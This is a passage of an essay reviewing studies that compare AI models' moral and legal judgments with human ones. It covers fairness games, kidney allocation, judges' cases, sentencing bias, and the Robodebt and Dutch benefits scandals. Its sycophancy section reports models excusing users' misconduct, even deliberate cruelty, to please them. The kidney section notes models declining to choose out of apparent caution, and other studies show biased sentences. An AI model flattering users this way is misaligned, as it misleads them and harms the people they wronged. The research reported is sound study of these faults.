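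Liu and colleagues conclude that the models used emotion-like states to decide. A simpler explanation is that once a model has written that a split feels very unpleasant, punishing is the natural way to continue. Either explanation leaves the problem that the player who proposed 16:14 was more likely to lose everything in the rounds with ratings, though he had done nothing worse. If a court form asked a model how it felt about John's theft before asking for his sentence, the model might choose a longer sentence.

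The researchers also suggest that models are developing somewhat as children do, from all-or-nothing reactions towards balancing fairness against cost. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people overall than the other two, and their decisions depended more on cost. But two models of each kind are weak evidence for a trend, and DeepSeek-R1 had even higher odds of punishing than GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four. Developers have since replaced all four models, so researchers would need to repeat the game on current ones, preferably with a penalty that players can adjust, before calling those models harsh.

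### One kidney and two patients

Newer models were more lenient than people in a medical setting. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of the 12 both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The human answers came from an earlier study of kidney transplants by Chan and colleagues.

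In these cases two patients need the same kidney, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. They are alike except that patient B drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly, any of which can contribute to kidney failure. In one set of cases, the kidney has gone to patient A because of B's habit. On average, the models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42. The models rated B slightly less responsible than people did for the illness (3.76 against 3.94) and for not getting the kidney (3.37 against 3.56). These differences came from the models that answered without reasoning first. The reasoning models matched people closely on all the questions.

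Both models and people also held B less responsible for losing the kidney if he had quit smoking after his diagnosis. The models' rating of his responsibility fell from 3.81 to 2.92, and people's fell by a similar amount, 0.79. This resembles leniency for repentance, one of Tasioulas's grounds for mercy, though a person may quit smoking only out of fear.

People and models differed on who should get the kidney. In this second set of cases, B had already given up his harmful habit, and his doctor expected him to do as well as A after a transplant. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and the rest preferred to choose the recipient at random. The models chose random selection in 82.6% of trials. They also gave an average of 5.6 out of 7 to the statement that deciding by B's habit would be unfair, compared with 3.9 for people. But Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and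 GPT-5.4-mini chose B about a fifth of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues say that reasoning widens the gap. With reasoning turned on, the seven models that support it held B more responsible for his illness and for losing the kidney, but they decided at random in 88.0% of trials, up from 81.5% with it off. The gap did widen on average, but most of the change came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The other five rarely chose A in either mode.

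The models also usually opted for a random choice when the treatment was an expensive drug for lung cancer or a hip replacement. Smoking doesn't cause the hip condition but makes the surgery riskier, which gives a hospital a medical reason to prefer the non-smoker. The models chose A somewhat more often in the hip case, in 23% of trials compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer. But only a few models accounted for the increase, and it could be due to chance.

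The researchers also varied what B could have known. In one version, he knew that his habit could damage his kidneys. In another, he didn't know, had no easy way to find out, and lived among people who mostly didn't know either. The models' average rating of his responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 out of 7 in the first version to 2.08 in the second. People's average ratings varied by only 0.41 across the versions. The models excused B about as much when a person or an AI agent had wrongly told him that the habit was safe, with little difference between the two.

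On this point the models look more discerning than the people. A man who couldn't have known that smoking would harm his kidneys has done much less to deserve his illness than one who knew and kept smoking. Hosseini and colleagues add that access to reliable health information is unequal, so a model that reasons this way will be more lenient towards patients from poorly informed communities. That seems right if responsibility should matter at all, though someone who thinks only medical need should count will object to asking about responsibility.

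### Compassion, impartiality or caution

The models chose a lottery, which is an odd way to show compassion for patient B, because someone concerned only for him would give him the kidney. Concern for both patients might favor a lottery, but it would then be hard to distinguish from impartiality.

Mercy doesn't fit well either. Suppose B deserves to lose his place because of his drinking, and a doctor spares him that by drawing lots. Her leniency halves A's chance of living. The grocer can forgive what John owes him but not what John owes a neighbor, and the doctor seems to be in a similar position towards A, so this would be a strange kind of mercy. But the models' ratings suggest that justice doesn't count against B, since they rated it unfair to decide by his drinking.

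On that view, the lottery is just. The two patients are medically identical, so they should be treated alike unless B's past is a relevant difference. Most people apparently thought it was, but most of the models didn't. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the human answers to the idea that people should get what they deserve, and the models' answers to equal treatment. They take neither side and point out that there is no consensus in favor of allocating treatment by past behavior.

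The researchers also examined five models' written reasons on the kidney question. In 279 trials, a model had rated B highly responsible but still decided at random. In 97% of these, it acknowledged his responsibility but set it aside in favor of fairness or equal treatment. This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because a program sorted the reasons by keywords and almost any defense of a lottery will mention fairness. Also, two of the five models gave only explanations written for a reader, because OpenAI doesn't release their internal reasoning.

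Another possibility is that training has made the models cautious. The people whose ratings shape a model tend to mark down answers that look discriminatory, and a lottery is the safest choice for a model that has learned to avoid them. Some of Hosseini and colleagues' own checks support this explanation. When they gave five models the option "decline to choose" instead of "decide randomly", the models took it in 59.1% of trials, compared with 79.3% for the random option. Declining leaves the decision to someone else and doesn't give the patients equal chances, so a principle of equal chances can't explain those answers. The researchers stress the drop, but the models still declined in most trials, which looks a good deal like caution.

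The models' choices also depended on whether the researchers asked the questions together or separately, which is irrelevant to the kidney decision. In the main experiment, each model answered a long series of similar cases in one session. When the researchers asked each question separately, random choice fell from 83% to 64% of trials, though it was still the most common answer.

Against this, Hosseini and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dickerson and others, in which models rarely tossed a coin between patients who differed in age, general health or number of dependents. If models were only avoiding controversy, they presumably would not rank patients by age either. So they seem to decide who lives on grounds such as age, but tend to avoid deciding on the basis of blame.

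The evidence best fits a learned preference for equal treatment, with some caution added. A preference learned in training can be as much a principle as one that people learn from parents and teachers. It matters more whether the model applies the preference for reasons, and in particular whether it would drop the lottery when equal treatment was no longer a concern.

It might help to know which stage of training is responsible. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, gave five classic dilemmas to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. One dilemma resembles John's: a husband must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford for his dying wife. The models gave similar answers across the dilemmas, usually stressing harm prevention, fairness and the circumstances of the case. Neuman and colleagues think the models' caution and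 concern about harm probably come from tuning, and their knowledge of philosophy from the text they first learned to predict. They call this an inference because companies don't let outsiders separate the stages. Researchers could put the kidney question to both the untuned and tuned versions of a model whose developer publishes both. If only the tuned version chose to draw lots, tuning would be the likely cause.

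Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist in a legal case, where responsibility normally leads to a penalty. People also show a gap, though a milder one, when rules are involved, as in the labeling study by Balagopalan and colleagues.

### Excusing the person who asks

Patient B is a character in a story, so offending him has no consequences for the model. But a user who describes his own bad behavior reads the answer and may rate it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, can include excusing what they have done.

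In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum voters had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

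Models are sometimes lenient about both minor misconduct and deliberate cruelty. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), one writer found no bins in a park and hung his bags of trash from a tree. GPT-4o praised his intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins. The most popular human reply was that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their trash home. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), Cheng describes a more serious case, in which a user kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour because he enjoyed making them suffer. Some models said this was hurtful, while others suggested that he was setting a boundary.

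That is cruelty in the sense Barrozo traces to Aquinas, delight at causing suffering, and the user had stated his motive outright. The models that talked about boundaries either failed to recognize the cruelty or recognized it and excused it. We can't tell which from their answers alone.

The example comes from a third collection, of 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or irresponsible acts. When the models clearly took a side, they endorsed the user's action 47% of the time, a figure that newspapers repeated widely. A typical model took a clear side on about 1,400 of the statements, so the figure doesn't mean that models approved of nearly half of all the bad behavior described to them.

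Cheng and colleagues also compared models with people on about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, where the human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. In the version of this work published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Even the least sycophantic model was far above the human rate, according to The Decoder.

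Voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every Reddit post, so the models could only agree with them or be more lenient. The 51% figure therefore doesn't show how often models blame people whom the voters had cleared. A model that cleared 51% of the guilty writers and 95% of the innocent ones would be lenient but still able to tell them apart, while one that cleared 51% of both would be guessing.

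The leniency affects the people who receive it. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute, followed by an answer that either excused their side or agreed with the voters. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that researchers had set up either to affirm them or not to. People who received affirming answers rated themselves more in the right, by about two points out of seven in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were also less willing to apologize or put things right, by about 1.5 points and half a point respectively. The affirming answers mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

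These experiments compare affirming answers with answers that don't affirm, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the affirmation and how much from the criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by including a neutral model that presents several points of view without taking a side. As its title indicates, affirmation also affected how people felt about dealing with one another.

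If John asked one of these models whether he was wrong to take the food, it might well answer that he had done what any father would do. That would be an acquittal, even though it sounds merciful, because a merciful judge would tell him he did wrong and then spare him. The answer might also harm him, since the grocer and the court are less likely to be lenient with a man who no longer thinks he has anything to apologize for.

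The model affected people through what it told them about their actions, not through its kind tone. In ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Lee says the team also tried giving the same content in a more neutral way, and it made no difference. It would be worth testing the reverse, a warm answer that tells John plainly that he owes the grocer money.

Users' preferences can make the problem worse. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the affirming answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward the model for excusing people. Developers also have some reason to resist this, and OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. When asked about the *Science* paper, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on the problem, and their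 newer models may do better.

### Judgment or habit

Models were stricter than people with a stranger who took one point too many, but more lenient with a patient who had damaged his own kidneys and with users who had behaved badly. These differences could still reflect a single outlook. A model that cared more about equality than about what people deserve would punish anyone who departed from an equal split, and would give two patients equal chances of a kidney. Hosseini and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Lei and others in which GPT-4o was more oriented towards social justice than people were, which fits this explanation.

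Concern for equality doesn't explain why models excuse users, though. Equal concern for the person left waiting on the video call would count against the man who enjoyed making them wait. Nobody has shown that any single model behaves in all these ways, because each study tested different models. The models that punished the 16:14 split were much older than those that drew lots for the kidney.

The other explanation is that models learn a different habit for each kind of task. In texts about fairness games, people often punish unfair players, medical ethics texts teach equal treatment and informed consent, and users reward supportive answers. Liu and colleagues suspect something like this in their own results, where models seemed to follow a learned rule to punish unfairness and adjusted it little to the circumstances. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) makes a similar argument about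 flattery. A human flatterer wants something and chooses whom to flatter, whereas a model flatters every user on every topic because its training favors agreement.

Judgment can rely on habit, as an experienced judge's does. Her habits are good if her severity changes when the reasons change and stays the same when they don't. The medical study gives the best evidence that models can do this, because they rated B less responsible when B had stopped the dangerous habit or could not have known the danger. The strongest evidence against it comes from the fairness game, where the models punished a small unfairness about as readily as a large one, and punished more after being asked about their feelings.

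Researchers can test whether a model is lenient towards users by changing who tells the story. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses the term "moral endorsement" for agreeing with whichever side of a moral conflict the user presents. Researchers could give a model the same facts about John's theft three times, writing as John, as the grocer and as a court clerk. If the model told John that he had done nothing wrong and told the grocer that he was the victim of a crime, its verdict would depend on who was asking. Neuman and colleagues found that models usually defended their choices when challenged on the classic dilemmas, so they don't always give way. They may do so mainly when the user's own conduct is in question, which is when a user who has done wrong most needs an honest answer.

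All these comparisons use people's judgments as the standard, and those judgments can be wrong. Reddit voters read only one side of a dispute, and their verdicts probably reflect American norms. The players who stopped punishing when the price rose were saving fractions of a cent, not showing mercy. People seem to have had the better sense of proportion about the 16:14 split. They may not have in the kidney case, where they held patient B almost as responsible for his illness when he had no way of knowing the danger as when he knew and carried on.

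## How AI models decide cases that human judges have decided

Most people have never applied the law to anyone, so their verdicts are a doubtful standard for a machine that might sentence John. Judges apply it for a living, and legal scholars have run experiments in which several hundred judges decided versions of the same case that differed in a few details. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have since given AI models the cases from two of these experiments.

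### A war crimes appeal

The first case was an appeal from an international tribunal that had convicted a man of war crimes. The case was real, apart from the changes the experiment needed. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes each with the file and asked them whether the conviction should stand.

Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, a difference that had no bearing on the legal question. The precedent, an earlier ruling on that question, either supported the conviction or counted against it.

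Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. The effect is large, but with about 16 judges for each defendant, it amounts to a difference of roughly seven judges.

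*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports on 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character. They also differed from the judges in how they consulted the documents in the file.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, which decided much as the students had. Mousicos (2025), in *Study*, a report for the news site Tech.co, says GPT-4o followed precedent over 90% of the time and the students 85%. She adds that sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time, but this can't be literally right, because each judge saw only one defendant and nobody can tell which judges would have decided differently about the other.

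Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide as the judges had. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. They explained legal realism, the theory that judges respond to many things besides the law. They also told it to take sympathy into account. They reported little success in their first draft and none in a later revision. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge what was sympathetic about the defendant and then dismiss it as legally irrelevant.

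Legal scholars call this formalism, which means deciding a case by the rule or precedent, without regard to sympathy or circumstances outside it. The summary describes formalism as deeply embedded in the model's architecture, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, GPT-4o usually reversed its choice when told to put the other value first, so it can change its priorities on request. Something about the legal setting probably kept it from doing so here. It may have learned that a good judge doesn't cite sympathy as a reason for a decision.

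### Rules, standards and a car accident

The second case was about a car accident. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave it to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide it. The main question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which determined whether there was a cap on the injured person's damages.

American courts decide which state's law applies to an accident in two ways. Under the older rule, the judge applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under the newer standard, she applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, weighing where the accident happened, where the people involved live, and other connections. If two Nebraskans collide just over the border in Kansas, a court that uses the rule will apply Kansas law, but a court that uses the standard may well choose Nebraska law because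 both drivers live there.

A rule generally specifies which fact settles the case, as in "a month in jail for theft." A standard, such as "a sentence in proportion to the offense," sets a goal and leaves the weighing to the judge, so two careful judges could apply it to the same theft and disagree.

Klerman and Spamann told some judges they sat in Wyoming, which uses the rule, and others that they sat in South Dakota, which uses the standard. They also varied which state's law the facts pointed to, and whether the injured person or the person being sued was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), they report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary for a law blog, posted by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less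 Than We Thought*, the researchers add that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to go by the place of the accident anyway.

Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 and several other models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard, but some of the other models did not. According to news reports of the paper, the judges followed the law 52% of the time.

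A rate of 52% could come from guessing, or from judges applying a principle other than the one in the law. The facts pointed to one state's law in half the versions and to the other's in the rest, so a judge who always awarded full compensation would have followed the law about half the time.

In this experiment, "following the law" means only reaching the result that a straightforward reading of the legal doctrine gives. Posner and Saran count any other result as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did. They grant that a judge who reaches another result under a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. Judges who had to apply the rule had no such discretion, but their decisions were also less predictable than Klerman and Spamann had expected.

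The models' perfect record shows that they can apply a legal doctrine to a short set of facts, but not what they would do if the doctrine led to an unjust result. The original experiment was also published before GPT-5 existed, so the model's training data may have included discussions of it.

### Accuracy or rigidity

In a passage quoted in *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport), Posner and Saran defend the judges. They argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They also note that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did. Since few people think that students judge better than professionals, they conclude that GPT-4o judges worse than professionals do.

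Experienced judges are probably better than students overall, but that doesn't mean every difference between them is an improvement. Judges are also older, busier and more used to having their own way, which could explain why they departed from precedent. Neither experiment measured whether these departures led to better decisions, so neither shows that they were wise.

The war crimes case gives little reason to think the judges were practicing equity. They responded to a description of the defendant that had nothing to do with how well the rule fitted his case.

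It's hard to call this mercy either. The judges in the first experiment had to decide whether the conviction should stand, not how long the man should spend in prison. If he did what the law forbids, a merciful judge would uphold the conviction and look for a reason to shorten his sentence, perhaps remorse. A judge who overturns the conviction because the man seems decent has treated him as innocent, and she would have left a less likable man in prison for the same acts. Spamann and Klöhn call the effect of sympathy a bias.

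A larger study by the same research group, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), makes it even harder to believe that judges depart from precedent only to prevent injustice. In it, 299 judges from seven countries decided a war crimes appeal and set the prison sentence. The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant, and gave each judge a short, medium or long sentence at random as an anchor, a figure that tends to pull later estimates towards it. The precedent had a barely detectable effect, smaller by the researchers' estimate than the effects of the anchor and of irrelevant facts about the defendant. If the judges had departed from precedent only to prevent injustice, a figure chosen at random shouldn't have influenced them.

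The car accident is a better example for the judges' defenders. Sympathy had no effect there, and a judge who ignores a cap on damages may be seeking corrective justice by restoring everything the victim lost. But this probably isn't equity either, because a legislature that caps damages has foreseen that some injured people will get less than they lost.

Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge and co-author of *Cyber-U*, describes a third way of dealing with a bad rule. If the law compels a bad result, she says, she will reluctantly reach it, but she may add a footnote saying she dislikes it and urge the higher court to reconsider. Her decision is as strict as GPT-4o's would be, but she has alerted the people who can change the rule to the problem. GPT-4o could already recognize what was sympathetic about a defendant, so a court could similarly have it apply the rule to John and attach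 a note about his hunger, addressed to whoever has the power to be merciful.

### The official story

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued in an April 2026 lecture that the models are formalist because they learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. He said they have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind real decisions.

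The first experiment on judges supports this. Their decisions depended on the defendant's character, but their written reasons never mentioned it. A model trained on opinions like these would learn that a defendant's character doesn't matter. Students learn from the same kind of opinions, which could explain why they resemble the model even if neither lacks wisdom.

This explanation is incomplete, because language models also train on biographies of judges, newspaper reports of trials and a century of writing by legal realists, all of which describe what judicial opinions leave out. GPT-4o should have been able to use this material when Posner and Saran asked it to predict what judges would do, but its decisions still didn't match the judges'.

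Posner also objects that models can't reliably explain their decisions, because the reasons they give may not be what produced the decisions. This is true, but the judges' written reasons have the same fault. A defendant who read the opinion in his case would have found a discussion of precedent and no sign that the judge had disliked him. If John's judge lets him off because he reminds her of her son, but cites a precedent instead, the next hungry thief can't ask for the same leniency, because he doesn't know why John received it.

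In *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), Pruss and Allen criticize the use of AI models to find out what ordinary people mean by the words in a legal text. For example, appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the court decided the case on other grounds. Supporters hope such evidence will leave less room for judges' personal views. Pruss and Allen reply that people still have to use discretion to derive a meaning from such evidence, and that applying a legal term always involves a judgment about what ought to happen. They add that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law has no democratic legitimacy.

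Suppose a statute doubles the penalty for theft from a dwelling, and the grocer lives above his store. A model could report how most people use the word "dwelling", but whether John, who walked into the store during opening hours, should serve two months instead of one depends on why the legislature wanted to protect homes. The criticism applies much better to the standard, which requires somebody to decide which relationship is the most significant, than to a rule as plain as the one about where an accident happened.

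### Models that respond to the person

Other research compares models with judges on sentence length, where the law usually leaves more discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as a conservative benchmark, because nobody knows the correct one. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. This is good evidence of consistency, but the measure also treats justified departures from the average as errors. If nine judges give John a month and a tenth gives him a week because she believes he is sorry, she counts as the least accurate of the ten.

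A model can also be close to the average overall and still treat some kinds of people worse than others. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for this using Chinese criminal cases. They started from 1,100 court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They excluded cases in which the law makes the detail relevant, as it does with a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 kinds of detail.

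Hu and colleagues checked models for three faults. A model is inconsistent if the prison sentence it gives changes when an irrelevant detail of the case changes. It is biased if those changes tend to give one group longer sentences. The third fault is that its sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. For example, if a man and a woman each really got 150 months and a model gives him 100 and her 200, it is biased but equally inaccurate about both.

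Hu and colleagues found that all three faults were widespread across the models, and that personal details such as sex or ethnicity produced the strongest biases. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. Models that predicted real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased. This may be because the real sentences were themselves biased, so a model that predicted them well would reproduce the bias. If so, how closely a model matches judges' decisions is a poor measure of justice.

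*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether five models from 2025, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, share some known human biases. Sierra Liu gave the models short cases that differed in one detail. She averaged ten usable answers to each version of a case and compared the differences with results from earlier studies of people.

| Detail that changed | What the models gave | Difference in people | Difference in models |
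|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks Lucia's iPad instead of returning it intact | Rating of Lucia's moral character, out of 9 | 0.5 higher | 0.5 to 1.9 higher |
| A company that discriminated against staff is prestigious, not ordinary | Compensation | 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| The person who stole from patients is a doctor, not a receptionist | Prison sentence | 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
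| An expert witness comes from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | 1.5 higher | 0.1 to 0.6 higher |

The models were at least as biased as people when they rated Lucia's character, since her broken iPad is no evidence of it. Psychologists call this tendency to see victims as more moral the virtuous victim effect, and some think it exists because admiring victims motivates people to help them and to punish whoever hurt them. If models work the same way, they might give John a longer sentence for stealing from a grocer if the file described the grocer's hardships at length. But Liu measured only how the models rated Lucia, not whether higher ratings lead to harsher punishment.

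The models were mostly less biased by status than people were, though not every difference in the table is necessarily a bias. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist, but that may be because patients have to trust doctors more, which makes the doctor's betrayal worse.

People in an earlier study also had a lower opinion of a sexual assault victim who had first agreed to some intimacy. No model in Liu's study did, but only the two versions of ChatGPT answered both forms of that case. Both gave the woman the top score each time, so a small difference might not have shown up.

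These results are preliminary, since Liu used only one case for each detail and took the human figures from studies with different cases. The models' answers also varied widely between identical runs. They rated the likelihood of a death sentence anywhere from 3 to 9 out of 10.

### When the defendant speaks

Defendants also try to sway a court with their own statements. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, with two different defendants for each, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them. GPT-5.4 also wrote each defendant a statement of about 15 sentences that justified the act, expressed remorse, asked for sympathy or combined these. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and reached verdicts with and without the statement.

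Wu scored the verdicts from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime. Across more than 400,000 decisions, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same after the statement, depending on the model. The average verdict became more severe in 15 of the 20 models, but no model's average shifted by more than 0.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harsher verdicts in 13.7% of comparisons and more lenient ones in 7.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash gave harsher verdicts in 5.3% and more lenient ones in 15.0%.

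Wu compares this with research on human jurors, who may take an emotional plea as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. The models might also have been responding to what the statements admitted. In one case, a woman whose partner died of a stab wound asks the jury for understanding, but she also admits stabbing him when she says that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. A careful juror might convict her of something more serious because of that admission, without holding her emotion against her. Comparing her plea with an unemotional statement of the same facts would be one way to separate the effect of the emotion from that of the admission.

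The simulated jurors were also more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds like their own and harsher towards those from opposite ones. This complicates the argument of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who value human jurors because jurors could have been in the defendant's place. If jurors find it easier to imagine themselves in some defendants' place than in others', they will show mercy unevenly. However, a model's verdicts when it plays a conservative juror may reflect a stereotype of such jurors, and may differ from the verdicts it would give without a role.

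Wu's results are no reason for John to stay silent. The simulated jurors had to decide what the defendant was guilty of, which John doesn't need to contest. His plea would go to whoever sets the sentence, who can properly consider repentance and hardship.

GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character when a precedent answered the legal question. The models in Liu's and Hu and colleagues' studies had to choose a number, such as a sentence or a sum of money, that no rule fixed exactly. Models may be formalists only where the law gives an answer, and respond to irrelevant details where it leaves them discretion. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and cases. Researchers could test it by having one model decide the war crimes appeal and then set the sentence, as the 299 judges did, with the defendant remorseful in some versions and merely charming in others. A model that shortened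 the sentence for remorse but not for charm would be responding to a reason for mercy, while one that shortened it equally for both would have picked up the judges' bias.

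## Automated decisions in benefits and sentencing, and what the public accepts

The sentences in those experiments were hypothetical, but governments have automated parts of real decisions that take away people's money or liberty. The systems they used match records, apply a formula or add up points, and are much simpler than language models. The results are weak evidence of how well a language model would judge, but they show what can happen to people with good grounds for leniency when nobody looks at their case.

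### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it believed people were not entitled to. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's summary of the later public inquiry, the scheme covered payments from as far back as 2010–11 and relied heavily on a method called income averaging.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for the whole year. The scheme compared those figures with the income people had reported. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, it spread the year's earnings evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

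Suppose John earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and lived on benefits for the other half. He reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging spreads his $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so he appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight when he reported no income, and the department asks for some of his benefits back. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that the method assumes stable earnings throughout the year. It works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

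The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement the next year.

The inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Of the conceptions of cruelty that Barrozo distinguishes, the one that focuses on neglected victims is closest to Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

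Officials chose an unlawful rule for Robodebt, and automation let them apply it on a scale that clerks could not have managed. The software did the arithmetic it was supposed to do, so it does not deserve most of the blame. A clerk with a calculator and the same instructions would have produced the same kind of false debts, though far fewer. The department had averaged incomes before. According to the inquiry's report, quoted in the Australian law journal LSJ, it had done so seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that made the answer more reliable. Robodebt dropped those precautions and was meant to cover more than 850,000 possible overpayments.

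Human review also existed, and it often reached the right answer. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, but the scheme kept applying it to people who hadn't appealed. This weakens the case for letting a machine apply the rules and relying on people to correct the results. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing such decisions when they involve significant points of law, and bringing them to the attention of senior officials.

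The department could mark a person's file to show that he was vulnerable. The commission recommended removing any feature that let this mark expire automatically, without anyone speaking to him. It also recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, and respond proportionately to hardship.

These changes would help people who owe money and can't pay. But for most of Robodebt's victims, mercy would have been the wrong remedy. If an official halves John's false debt because his children are hungry, she is still taking money he doesn't owe. He needs her to get the facts right, which is a matter of justice.

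Véliz worries that people will escape responsibility by blaming algorithms. In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission did at least look for responsible people, investigating six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the main fault was that the rule was too severe. The Dutch state pays parents a childcare allowance and checks their entitlement afterwards. For years the tax authority treated that entitlement as all or nothing. Suppose a mother received €9,000 towards a €10,000 bill but could only prove that she had paid €9,500 of it. She had to return the whole €9,000, whether she had lost one receipt or claimed for a child who did not exist.

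A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. An early official estimate was that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the government has since recognized more than 40,000. Officials decided that some parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them the repayment plans that other debtors could get. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

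Software played a smaller part in the Netherlands than in Australia. The tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and officials then checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had taken into account whether applicants were Dutch nationals, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials got no explanation of why an application had scored high. Other parents came under suspicion without the model being used. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report, for example, concerned 232 families whose allowances the tax authority had stopped during a fraud investigation into their childminding agency.

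The model and the all-or-nothing rule caused different harms. Without the model, officials would have found parents to check in some other way, and a missing receipt would still have ruined those parents. A perfectly fair model under the same rule would only have spread the ruin more evenly. Without the rule, the model would still have unjustly subjected foreigners to more checks, but a mother who couldn't account for €500 might have lost €500 or less.

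The committee criticized parliament itself for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances. The law had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from it when the result was unreasonably harsh. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict reading for years, but in October 2019 it ruled that the tax authority could reduce an allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had failed to prove, and could weigh the parent's circumstances when reclaiming money.

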